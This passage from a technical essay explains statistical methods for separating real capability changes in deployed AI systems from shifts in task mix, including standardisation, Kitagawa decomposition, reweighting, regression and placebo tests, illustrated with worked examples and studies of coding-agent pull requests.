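A fresh random sample also allows another correction, which Fiedler found more reliable than Rogan–Gladen. It adjusts the sample's human-rated success rate based on the difference between the judge's success rate for all current sessions and its rate for the sample. In biology, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays accurate when the human-rated sample and the live traffic have different success rates, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The choice depends on whether a provider can get new human ratings each period or has to reuse old ones.

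Labels for long agent sessions are the hardest to check. Anthropic says Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. It compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, and with automatically recorded data. More than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This supports the labels for the kind of work, but it can't show whether the code did what the user wanted.

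## Comparing like with like by stratifying and standardising

If the success measure and task labels stay constant, a provider can calculate what each period's success rate would have been if users had brought the same mix of tasks. Demographers have long used this method, called standardisation, to compare countries' death rates. Pullum's *Standardization* (1978) describes a country's crude death rate as the average of its death rates at each age, weighted by each age's share of the population. A country with many old people can therefore have a high crude death rate even if people there live long lives.

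For success rates, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose strata from facts that exist before the system acts, such as the opening request, the attached files and the user's sign-up date. Any difficulty labels should come from a frozen rater.
2. Count the sessions in each stratum in both periods. Merge strata with too few sessions, and set aside those that occur in only one period.
3. Compute each stratum's success rate in each period.
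4. Fix a set of reference shares that add up to one. It is safer to choose them before seeing the rates, because different shares can give different answers.
5. Multiply each stratum's rate by its reference share and add up the results, once for each period.

If $W_k$ is the reference share of stratum $k$ and $r_{k,t}$ its success rate in period $t$, the standardised rate is

$$R^*_t = \sum_k W_k \, r_{k,t} .$$

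The shares are the same in every period, so $R^*_t$ can change only if the success rate changes in at least one stratum.

### Two reference mixes, two answers

In the earlier two-month example, the overall rate fell although both strata improved. Standardising turns the fall into a rise.

| Reference shares | Month 1 | Month 2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month's own (the raw rate) | 80% | 70.5% | −9.5 |
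| Month 1's (80% routine, 20% hard) | 80% | 84% | +4.0 |
| Month 2's (50% routine, 50% hard) | 65% | 70.5% | +5.5 |

Both standardised changes are correct, but they measure improvement on different mixes of tasks. Month 2's success rates would have produced an overall rate of 84% on month 1's tasks, which is 4.0 points higher than month 1's actual rate. Month 1's success rates would have produced 65% on month 2's tasks, which is 5.5 points lower than month 2's actual rate.

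The second gain is larger because success rose by 8 points on hard sessions and 3 points on routine ones, and month 2's shares give hard sessions more weight. Any other reference mix would give a gain between 3 and 8 points. With 10,000 sessions a month, the 95% margins of error are about ±0.9 points for the gain of 4.0 and ±1.4 for the gain of 5.5. The margin is wider with month 2's shares because they put half the weight on hard sessions, and month 1 had only 2,000 hard sessions.

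### Kitagawa's decomposition

Standardising removes the mix effect, but a provider may also want to know how large it was. Write $\Delta w_k$ and $\Delta r_k$ for the changes in a stratum's share and success rate between periods 0 and 1. The change in the overall rate is then exactly

$$\Delta R = \sum_k w_{k,0}\,\Delta r_k + \sum_k r_{k,0}\,\Delta w_k + \sum_k \Delta w_k\,\Delta r_k .$$

In the example, the three sums are +4.0, −15.0 and +1.5 points. The last sum is positive because the mix shifted towards the stratum that improved more. It arises only when the success rates and the mix both change, so it can't be clearly attributed to either.

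The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the usual solution in 1955, which gives half of this joint term to each side:

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_{k,0}+w_{k,1}}{2}\,\Delta r_k}_{\text{within-stratum change}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{r_{k,0}+r_{k,1}}{2}\,\Delta w_k}_{\text{mix effect}} .$$

Averaged over the two months, routine tasks have a 65% share and a 91.5% success rate, and hard tasks have a 35% share and a 44% success rate. The within-stratum change is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 8 = +4.75 points, which is also the average of the two standardised gains, 4.0 and 5.5. The mix effect is −0.30 × 91.5 + 0.30 × 44 = −14.25 points. Together, the within-stratum change and the mix effect equal the observed fall of 9.5 points. Splitting the joint term equally is a convention, but it treats the two months alike, so swapping them changes only the signs of the effects.

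The within-stratum change can be interpreted separately for each stratum. Routine sessions contributed 1.95 points and hard ones 2.8. But the two parts of the mix effect (−27.45 and +13.2) mean little separately, because one stratum's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

The components of the decomposition sum to the total change whatever strata the provider picks, so an exact sum is no evidence that the strata are good. Decomposing a change also differs from finding what predicts success. The U.S. Census Bureau's 1993 manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race, which may strongly predict whether a person is poor even though changes in racial composition explain little of the difference between two years' poverty rates. Similarly, task type can matter a great deal for success but contribute nothing to a trend if the task mix stays the same.

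Anthropic published a split of this kind in June 2026, for autonomy rather than success. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap came from users delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs, such as apps, explanations and emails.

Different models don't seem to explain the gap. Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, but among conversations with Sonnet, another class of Claude model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy. Splitting by output type has a weakness, because the types describe what Claude produced. If Claude Code answers a request with a working script where chat would give an explanation, a difference between the products will look like a difference in task mix.

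### How finely to divide the sessions

When strata are coarse, a mix effect remains within them, as in the earlier example where routine sessions shifted from small edits to quick questions. Treating quick questions, small edits and hard sessions as separate strata would make the standardised change in that example zero, which is correct because the system hadn't changed.

As strata get finer, each soon contains too few sessions. Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks in its sample of a million Claude.ai conversations, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations. The other tasks therefore averaged at most about 250 conversations each, enough to estimate a task's success rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, they would average two or three each.

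A stratum with few sessions adds little error to the standardised rate if its reference share is also small. For example, if a stratum has 25 sessions and half succeed, its sampling error adds about ±0.2 percentage points at a reference share of 1%, but about ±4 points at 20%. The main concern is therefore strata that are rare in one period but common in the reference mix.

A provider can decide how finely to stratify by starting with a few strata and splitting them step by step. If a split changes the standardised result noticeably, as it does with the quick questions, the coarser strata were hiding a mix effect. If further splits make no difference, they mostly add empty cells. This check can't detect differences that none of the labels record.

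Empty cells break the overlap condition, which requires each kind of session to occur in both periods. A stratum with no sessions in month 1 has no earlier success rate to compare with, so the provider has to merge it with a similar stratum or leave it out. The provider should then report the share of each period's sessions it left out, because a standardised gain that covers 95% of current sessions is much more informative than one that covers 60%.

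### Suppressed and thin strata

Privacy rules may remove small cells before an analyst sees them. Anthropic, for example, requires at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts, or 500 conversations and 250 accounts for clusters of similar requests. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), the public files put the filtered conversations into a separate "not_classified" category for each task.

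This can distort a task's success rate, because the published tables divide each task's conversations by outcome. Suppose 50 of a task's 60 conversations succeed and 10 fail. The failures fall below the minimum of 15, so the file would show 50 successes and 10 unclassified conversations. An analyst who ignored the unclassified ones would get a success rate of 100% instead of 83%. If use doubled and the true success rate stayed the same, the 20 failures would appear in the file, and the measured rate would fall from 100% to 83%. Counting the unclassified conversations first as failures and then as successes gives lower and upper bounds on the success rate for each period.

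A provider that can see its own thin strata has another option, partial pooling. This moves a stratum's success rate towards the average for similar strata, and moves it further the fewer sessions the stratum has:

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{n_k r_k + m\,\bar r}{n_k + m} .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of sessions in the stratum, $\bar r$ is the average rate of similar strata, and $m$ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward that average. If the average is 60% and the strata's true rates typically differ from it by about 9 points, $m$ should be about 30. A stratum with 20 sessions and a 40% success rate then gets an estimate of 52%. With 2,000 sessions and the same success rate, the estimate is 40.3%.

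Partial pooling can mislead when a stratum grows. If a hard type of task goes from 20 sessions to 2,000 and its success rate stays at 40%, the pooled estimate falls from 52% to 40.3%, a false decline of almost 12 points. The same effect would hide a real improvement of 12 points. This is a serious drawback for a provider watching for new capabilities, because users may bring many more of the tasks that a better system has made worthwhile. Pooling the changes instead avoids this problem. The provider estimates how much each stratum's success rate changed, then moves the uncertain estimates towards the average change in similar strata.

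### Choosing the reference mix

The choice of reference mix affects the change in the standardised success rate only when strata change by different amounts, but it can then determine whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose the success rate falls by 2 percentage points on routine sessions and rises by 6 on hard ones. The standardised rate falls by 0.4 points if routine sessions make up 80% of the reference mix, but rises by 2.0 points if they make up 50%.

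The baseline period's shares are the natural choice for a series that runs over many months, because they give every month the same weights. But they go out of date, so tasks that have become common since the baseline keep a small weight. Current shares reflect today's work but change every month, so a provider that uses them has to recompute the baseline's rate each time and can't combine the monthly results into a single series.

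Giving all strata equal weight usually isn't a good choice, because the rarest task then has as much influence as the most common one. Whatever weights the provider chooses, it should publish the change in each stratum alongside the standardised rate. In the example with the 0.4-point fall, a reader who saw only the total would miss the 6-point gain on hard tasks.

### Linking periods when tasks appear and disappear

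Over a year or two, some tasks die out and new ones take their place, until the current month has little in common with the baseline. Chain linking compares each month only with the one before, using the strata that occur in both, and adds up the within-stratum changes:

$$C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_k \frac{w_{k,t-1}+w_{k,t}}{2}\,\bigl(r_{k,t}-r_{k,t-1}\bigr) .$$

In each link, the provider rescales the shares of the strata present in both months so that they add up to one. A task that first appears in month 5 therefore enters the comparison between months 5 and 6, and the chain counts only later changes in its success rate, not its initial level. Like any comparison limited to shared tasks, the chain misses gains on tasks that users bring for the first time after an update.

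A chain can also drift, showing a change even when every share and success rate has returned to its starting value. In the invented example below, success on routine sessions stays at 90% all year. During term, students bring more hard tasks and gradually write better prompts for them. After the holidays, a new intake starts the cycle again.

| Time of year | Share of hard sessions | Success on hard sessions | Added to the chain (points) |
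|---|---|---|---|
| Before term | 20% | 40% | – |
| Start of term | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| End of term | 50% | 50% | +5 |
| Holidays | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Before the next term | 20% | 40% | −2 |

The chain ends the year 3 points up because the rise came when hard sessions were half of all sessions and the fall came when they were a fifth. Three such years would add 9 points with no change in the system. Comparing the first and last rows directly gives the correct change of zero.

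The provider can therefore check a chain against a direct comparison with the baseline, using only strata that occur in both periods. If the two disagree on those strata, the chain has probably drifted. Using fewer, longer links also reduces drift, especially if each link compares the same season in successive years.

### Pull requests from coding agents

The public AIDev dataset provides real outcomes for trying these methods. It contains 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) from December 2024 to July 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which its maintainers can merge or turn down. The agents have changed a lot since then, so the results are more useful for judging the methods than for choosing an agent.

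Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, analysed 7,156 of these pull requests. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation pull requests and 66.1% of those that added features. No agent had the highest rate on every type of task. Codex led on fixes with 83.0%, while Claude Code led on documentation with 92.3% and on features with 72.6%. Some of these leads rest on very few cases. Based on its share of documentation work, Claude Code had only 13 documentation pull requests, of which maintainers accepted 12. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on the same type of task, six passed the paper's strict test of statistical significance.

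*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used nearly the whole dataset and published counts and acceptance rates for each agent and task type, which is enough to compute standardised rates. The table gives these rates for Devin and Copilot, standardised across ten task types. Because the published rates are whole percentages, the results could be off by a few tenths of a point.

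| Task mix | Devin | Copilot | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own (the raw rate) | 53.7% | 43.0% | 10.7 |
| Copilot's | 51.3% | 43.0% | 8.3 |
| Devin's | 53.7% | 43.6% | 10.1 |

The gap is smaller when both agents are weighted by Copilot's task mix because fixes make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 26% of Devin's, and the two agents have almost the same acceptance rate on fixes (43% for Devin, 42% for Copilot). By Kitagawa's formula, differences within task types account for about 9.2 points of the gap, and the difference in task mix accounts for about 1.4. Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in acceptance, but task mix explains little of the gap between these two agents.

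Rahman and colleagues average each agent's acceptance rates across task types with equal weights, which puts Claude Code at 66% and Cursor at 67%. Weighted by the number of pull requests, the rates are about 59% and 65%. Equal weights are a problem because Claude Code's 88% on 8 build pull requests counts as much as its 57% on 250 feature pull requests.

### Was Devin's rise adjusted for task type?

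Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%, while the other agents' rates stayed largely stable. They estimated this trend by fitting a straight line to acceptance over time, without adjusting for task type.

They did check separately whether Devin's mix of tasks had changed. The share of features rose by 9.8 percentage points between the early and late parts of the period. Because they regard features as harder, they suggest the trend may understate Devin's real improvement.

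How a larger share of feature work changes the overall acceptance rate depends on which tasks it replaces. Given Rahman and colleagues' acceptance rates for Devin, moving 9.8 percentage points of share from documentation to features would lower the overall rate by 1.7 points. Moving the same share from fixes to features would raise it by 1.1 points, because maintainers accept Devin's features more often than its fixes.

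Each effect is small compared with a rise of about 20 points. A change in task mix could explain the whole rise only if more than half of Devin's pull requests had moved from performance work, where 35% were accepted, to documentation, where 71% were. Most of the rise must therefore have happened within task types. It could have come from improvements to Devin, easier work under the same labels, more experienced users or projects that accepted pull requests more readily.

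### What task types leave out

The two papers use the same dataset but rank Devin and Copilot in opposite orders. Copilot leads 68.0% to 61.6% in Pinna and colleagues' selection. They kept only closed pull requests that came from projects with permissive licences and that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Whether anyone comments can depend on what the agent submitted, so this filter carries the same risk as sorting sessions by length.

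The data also cover different periods, starting in December 2024 for Devin and May 2025 for Copilot. When Pinna and colleagues looked only at the 11 weeks shared by all five agents, Devin and Copilot tied at 68.0%. Aligning the dates removed a gap of 6.4 points, while adjusting for task mix in the fuller data changed the gap by only about 1.4 points.

The repository, meaning the project that receives the code, can matter even more. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AIDev pull requests that credit a co-author, usually a human, with those that don't. Across all agents, maintainers merged 53.8% of the co-authored pull requests and 79.8% of the others. Among Devin's pull requests, the merge rate was 33.5 percentage points higher for the co-authored ones. But within the same repository, that difference shrank to 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, so almost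 all of the apparent benefit of a co-author came from differences between repositories.

Devin's acceptance rate could similarly have risen because its later work went to projects that merge pull requests more readily. The rate would then rise within every task type even if Devin stayed the same. Neither Pinna and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues adjusted for repository, and Yu and colleagues didn't adjust for task type.

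For Copilot, the co-author advantage was still 36.2 points among pull requests in the same repository. It fell to 4.8 points among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), but only 38 of those had no co-author, so a moderate effect remains possible. A provider measuring capability shouldn't filter by number of commits, because that number depends on how the agent works.

Stratifying by task type also doesn't account for differences between users. Anthropic's tenure study found that experienced users succeeded more often even on the same kind of task, and the pull request studies don't measure users' skill. A provider can also stratify by tenure, but each added feature multiplies the number of cells. For example, the AIDev pull requests come from 2,807 repositories. Crossing these with ten task types gives about 28,000 cells, with little more than one pull request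 per cell on average, before dividing by agent or month.

Yu and colleagues addressed this with a regression that gives each pairing of agent and repository its own baseline. But only 391 pairings, with 12,301 pull requests, contained both co-authored and other work, so the remaining pull requests, almost two thirds of the dataset, could not contribute to the comparison.

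## Reweighting individual sessions and adjusting by regression

When sessions differ in so many ways that most cells of a table would be nearly empty, a provider can instead weight each current session individually so that the weighted sessions resemble those from the baseline period.

### Deriving the weights

Let $x$ stand for everything the provider knows about a session before the system acts. Sessions of kind $x$ have frequency $p_0(x)$ in the baseline period and $p_1(x)$ now, and the current system succeeds on them at the rate $r_1(x)$. The provider wants to know how often the current system would succeed on the baseline's sessions, which is

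$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,r_1(x) = \sum_x p_1(x)\,\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\,r_1(x) .$$

The right-hand side is an average over current sessions, with each session weighted by the density ratio $w(x) = p_0(x)/p_1(x)$. In practice, the provider divides the total weight of the successful sessions by the total weight of all sessions. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses such weights to turn a language model's scores on a labelled sample into a score for the mix of prompts in deployment.

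In the earlier two-month example, routine sessions made up 80% of month 1 and 50% of month 2, so each routine session in month 2 gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each hard session gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The 4,650 routine successes then count as 7,440 and the 2,400 hard ones as 960. The weighted success rate is 8,400 out of a total weight of 10,000, or 84%, the same as standardising to month 1's shares gave.

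With a long list of features, the provider can't count frequencies, because most combinations occur once or never. It can instead train a classifier to guess which period a session came from. If the training data contain equally many sessions from each period, the weight is the classifier's odds:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{baseline}\mid x)}{P(\text{current}\mid x)} .$$

The example has 13,000 routine sessions, 8,000 of them from month 1, so the odds that a routine session comes from month 1 are 8 to 5, or 1.6. For hard sessions they are 2 to 5, or 0.4. If the periods differ in size, the provider multiplies the odds by the ratio of current to baseline sessions.

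The classifier should use only features that could affect success. Mentions of a holiday or a newly released phone would help it tell the periods apart but would produce extreme weights for no benefit. Its probabilities also have to be accurate, so that about 70% of the sessions it gives a 70% chance of coming from the baseline do come from it. As a check, the provider can compare the weighted current sessions with the baseline on each feature. Average task length, for example, should be about the same in both.

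The classifier's accuracy also measures how much the mix has shifted. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses the AUROC for this in a procedure for checking credit-risk models. The AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks two random sessions, one from each period, in the right order. A value near 0.5 means the periods look alike on the chosen features. In the two-month example, the AUROC is 0.65. A high value doesn't mean that the shift affected success, since the classifier may have found differences that are irrelevant to success.

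### The cost in precision

Unequal weights waste some of the data. A common rule of thumb expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted sessions that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

For month 2, this is 10,000² / (5,000 × 1.6² + 5,000 × 0.4²), or about 7,353. The margin of error is therefore about 17% wider than it would be with equal weights. The formula uses only the weights, so it does not replace a margin calculated from the outcomes.

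### Sessions that occur in only one period

A kind of session that is new in the current period has a baseline frequency of zero, so its weight is zero and it drops out of the reweighted rate. This is easy to miss because a zero weight causes no visible problem in the calculation. Newly attempted tasks can be a sign of a capability gain, so the provider should count the sessions with weights near zero and examine them separately.

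Kinds of session that have almost disappeared are easier to notice. Suppose a kind made up 10% of the baseline sessions but makes up only 0.1% of the 10,000 current ones. Its ten remaining sessions get a weight of 100 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 925. If one of those ten had succeeded instead of failing, the reweighted success rate would be one percentage point higher. If the kind had disappeared completely, reweighting could not correct for its absence.

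Analysts often trim extreme weights, either by capping them or by dropping the sessions that have them. A cap of 5 in this example would raise the effective sample size to about 9,800. But it would also cut the rare kind's share of the total weight from 10% to about 0.6%, so the result would no longer be the success rate on the baseline's mix. Dropping the rare kind from both periods is clearer, because the provider can say that the comparison covers 90% of baseline sessions.

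### Regression and its hidden weights

Regression is an alternative that handles many features without computing weights explicitly. The equation has the same form as Anthropic's tenure regressions, with the period in place of the user's tenure:

$$y_i = \gamma_{k(i)} + \beta T_i + \delta^\top Z_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $T_i$ is 1 for current sessions and 0 for baseline ones, $Z_i$ contains other features, such as language and tenure, and $\beta$ is the adjusted change in success. As before, $y_i$ records whether session $i$ succeeded, and $\gamma_{k(i)}$ is the baseline success rate of its task, called a fixed effect.

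If the regression contains only the period and the task effects, $\beta$ is a weighted average of the changes within tasks. A task with $n_{k,0}$ baseline sessions and $n_{k,1}$ current ones gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{n_{k,0}\,n_{k,1}}{n_{k,0}+n_{k,1}} .$$

In the two-month example, these weights are 68% for routine sessions and 32% for hard ones. The estimated gain is 4.6 points, between the 4.0 points from month 1's mix and the 5.5 from month 2's. The formula gives more weight to tasks that are common in both periods, because their changes are the easiest to estimate precisely. The kind of session that fell from 10% to 0.1% would get only about 0.2% of the weight. Regression therefore has an effect similar to trimming, but the coefficient alone doesn't show this.

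Regression results also depend on the form of the equation. The equation above assumes that tenure makes the same difference on every task. If newcomers trail by 2 points on routine tasks and 12 points on hard ones, a single tenure coefficient will be wrong for both. And if the equation assumes a straight-line effect of task length, it will produce an adjusted change even when every current task is longer than every baseline task. That estimate would depend on the straight-line assumption, because there are no comparable sessions.

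### Combining a model with weights

A provider can also fit a model of success to the current sessions alone, use it to predict how the current system would do on each baseline session, and average the predictions. This outcome model lets the provider choose the reference mix, but the answer is only as good as the predictions. The doubly robust estimator adds a correction that uses the weights:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in\text{baseline}} m(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j\in\text{current}} w(x_j)\,\bigl(y_j - m(x_j)\bigr) .$$

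The first term is the average prediction, where $m(x)$ is the predicted chance of success. The second term weights the model's errors on current sessions, where outcomes are available, to match the baseline's mix. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. In the two-month example, a poor outcome model might ignore difficulty and predict 70.5% for every session, and poor weights might all equal 1.

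| Outcome model | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84% |
| Right | All equal to 1 | 84% |
| 70.5% for every session | Right | 84% |
| 70.5% for every session | All equal to 1 | 70.5% |

With the poor model and the right weights, the average prediction is 70.5%. The model's predictions are 22.5 points too low on routine sessions and 22.5 points too high on hard ones. After weighting, they are 13.5 points too low on average, and adding this to 70.5% gives an estimate of 84%.

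In practice, the model and the weights are both slightly wrong, but combining them still helps. Suppose the model overestimates success on hard sessions by 5 points and the weight for hard sessions is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The model alone would give 85.0%, the weights alone 82.3%, and the doubly robust estimate 83.75%. However, the model and the weights use the same features, so the method does not correct for a difference that the provider never recorded.

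### Comparing periods on a shared mix

Machine-learning researchers have developed similar methods to explain why a model performs worse on new data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing the two datasets on the kinds of input that are common in both. Their shared distribution gives each kind a frequency proportional to

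$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_0(x)\,p_1(x)}{p_0(x)+p_1(x)} .$$

To estimate it, they train a classifier to tell the baseline data from the new data. Each baseline case is weighted by the estimated chance that it came from the new data, and each new case by the estimated chance that it came from the baseline. The weights never exceed 1 and are largest for cases that resemble the other dataset. The total change then splits into three parts.

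| Part of the change | What moves | What stays fixed | Two-month example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift into the shared mix | Baseline mix to shared mix | Baseline success rates | −5.9 |
| Changed outcomes | Baseline rates to current rates | Shared mix | +4.6 |
| Shift out of the shared mix | Shared mix to current mix | Current success rates | −8.2 |

The parts add up to the observed fall of 9.5 points. The part due to changed outcomes matches the regression estimate of 4.6 points because both periods have the same number of sessions, in which case regression with task effects weights tasks by the shared mix.

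Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. They trained the model on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 0.8 percentage points of the drop to the shift into the shared mix, 6.3 (with a standard error of about one point) to changed outcomes, and 1.4 to the shift out of the shared mix.

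The researchers had created the changed outcomes by withholding each person's education from the model. Marylanders tend to be more educated, so people who looked identical in the remaining data had different chances of having a job. Adding education and retraining the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, a provider that doesn't record users' skill could mistake a change in skill for a change in capability, because both would appear under changed outcomes.

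In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the whole population. They attributed nearly all of the loss, 17.2 points, to the shift out of the shared mix and almost none to changed outcomes. This is correct for their purpose, since older people were new to the model. But if an AI system improved only on tasks that nobody had brought before, their method would also count that gain as a change in mix.

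The method requires some overlap between the periods and a classifier that estimates the probabilities well. It also compares only two periods at a time, so a monthly series needs a separate analysis for each pair.

### Dividing a change among several causes

A provider may also want to separate the effects of changes in users, tasks and prompts from one another. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a change in a model's performance among the parts of the process that produced the data, such as the age distribution of the patients or how illness depends on age. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among several players. For every subset of parts, the researchers estimate how performance would have changed if only those parts had shifted. A part's share is the difference it makes when added to the parts already included,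 averaged over every order of adding them.

In the two-month example, the two causes are the task mix and the success rates within strata. Changing the mix first lowers the overall rate by 15 points, and then changing the success rates raises it by 5.5. In the opposite order, changing the success rates raises it by 4 points, and then changing the mix lowers it by 13.5. Averaging the two orders gives −14.25 points for the mix and +4.75 for the success rates, the same as Kitagawa's decomposition. The Shapley method also works for more than two causes, although the number of subsets of causes doubles with each one added.

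Zhang and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which they trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. They created a known shift by removing some older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This supports the attribution to age but doesn't verify how the method divided the rest of the increase.

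The method assumes that the analyst knows which variables influence which others and has recorded all of them. It also assumes that every kind of case in the new data was possible in the old data, and that the parts shift independently. Deployed AI systems are likely to violate the independence assumption, because users bring harder tasks when a system improves. The method would attribute −14.25 points to the task mix even if the improvement had caused the mix to change.

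### When the system changes too

Cai et al. and Zhang et al. considered a fixed model, so a changed outcome for the same input meant that the world had changed. A deployed AI system can also change, and a changed outcome for the same input is then what the provider wants to detect. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes, for language models, between a shift in the prompts a frozen model receives and an update that changes how well the model does on given prompts.

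*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much the error rate on the original data can change when one model replaces another. The limit has separate terms for the difference between the models' outputs and for the shift in inputs, and it assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same. It restricts the size of the change but not its direction, so it can't show whether the new model is better. It also requires both models' outputs on the same inputs, which ordinary logs don't contain.

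An adjusted average can obscure a large change in a small share of sessions. If success rises by 30 points on 5% of sessions and stays the same on the rest, the adjusted rate rises by only 1.5 points. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether any subgroup has suffered a large loss of performance, and whether changed inputs or changed outcomes explain it. They criticise earlier methods for relying on causal knowledge that analysts rarely have. To avoid many trivial alarms, the user decides in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth reporting. A provider watching for new capabilities would reverse the test to look for large gains.

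*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) trains two classifiers to predict which period a session came from, one using only the input and the other using both the input and the outcome. If adding the outcome improves the predictions, success on the same kind of input must have changed. In a simulation where only the inputs changed, Oda's measure of this change stayed within 0.002 of zero, while a rival measure, which trains a model on each dataset and tests it on the other, rose to 0.346.

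The measure runs from 0 to 0.693, and the two-month example would score only about 0.0018, even though gains of 3 and 8 points are large enough to matter. A small flaw in the input-only classifier could produce a score that size. The score also doesn't show whether success rose or fell, so it is more useful as a first check than as an estimate. If the inputs alone nearly always identify the period, a score near zero is inconclusive, because the inputs from the two periods have too little in common.

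### When the records change

Reweighting can make an estimate worse if the way the provider records sessions has changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. They did this by reweighting older data to match the current customers. When they simulated a real fall in customers' activity, reweighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When they simulated a database fault that set half of the customers' activity to zero, reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

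The fault made active customers look inactive, so reweighting gave too much influence to customers who really were inactive. The same could happen to an AI provider whose logs stopped recording attached files. Requests to fix a large codebase would look like short questions, and reweighting would match them with the wrong baseline sessions. Leest and colleagues recommend weighting only on fields that the provider recorded the same way in both periods.

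### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

No adjustment covers what the logs leave out, such as the greater skill that early adopters may have had from the start.

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. Suppose some trait that the provider doesn't record, such as skill at writing prompts, changes the chance of success by $d$ among otherwise similar sessions. If the share of sessions with this trait rises from $q_0$ to $q_1$, it creates an apparent gain of

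$$(q_1 - q_0)\,d$$

even if the system stays the same. The adjusted gain in the two-month example is 4.0 points.

| Effect of the trait on success | Rise in its share that would explain 4.0 points |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 80 points |
| 10 points | 40 points |
| 20 points | 20 points |
| 40 points | 10 points |

Measured differences between users suggest which rows are realistic. In Anthropic's coding study, novices trailed other users by 13 to 18 points on verified success. With that gap, the novice share would have to fall by 22 to 31 points to create a 4-point gain. This is unlikely within a month unless the provider had just opened or closed a free plan. The tenure gap of about 4 points could explain the gain only if every session had moved from new users to experienced ones. However, several hidden differences could add up, and much smaller differences or shifts could explain a 1-point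 gain.

A stricter version allows for any hidden trait and considers the worst possible errors in the weights. The 4-point gain would disappear if the correct weight were 13% lower for every successful session and 15% higher for every failed one. Modest errors in the weights can therefore matter if they are related to the outcome, though a hidden trait that lined up so perfectly with success and failure would be unusual.

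### Testing the method where nothing changed

A placebo test applies the whole procedure to two periods between which the system is known not to have changed. The adjusted change should be close to zero, and anything beyond sampling error comes from hidden differences, changed records or a poor statistical model. Running the test on many pairs of periods shows how large these errors usually are. If a dozen placebo comparisons gave changes between −1.2 and +1.4 points, an adjusted gain of 4.0 points would stand out, but a gain of 1.0 would be within the range of the placebo results.

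The placebo periods should include the kinds of disturbance likely to affect the real comparison, such as the start of a school term or an advertising campaign. They can't include users' reactions to a better system, because the system didn't improve during those periods. A method that passes the placebo test may therefore still fail after a major update, when new users arrive and existing users try harder tasks.

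Periods without a change can also be hard to find. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored hundreds of language-model services by repeatedly recording the probabilities that each model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer, and found dozens of unexplained changes. A provider that builds on another company's model should run a similar check before treating a period as unchanged. In a learning deployment, the system as a whole may have no unchanged period, and the provider may have to use accounts with memory turned off, during weeks without further training.

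The provider can avoid this problem by creating an artificial shift. It takes the sessions from one week, splits them randomly in half, and removes most of the hard sessions from one half. The raw success rates will differ, but the adjusted change should be zero because both halves come from the same system. This tests only shifts in features the provider can select on, so it can reveal bad weights or a bad regression model but not a hidden difference between users.

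## Fixed task sets, held-back versions and randomised comparisons

Standardising and reweighting estimate how one version of a system would have done on another period's tasks. If the provider still has both versions, it can run them on those tasks and measure how they do. The earlier two-month example shows which runs the provider needs.

| | Month 1's tasks | Month 2's tasks |
|---|---|---|
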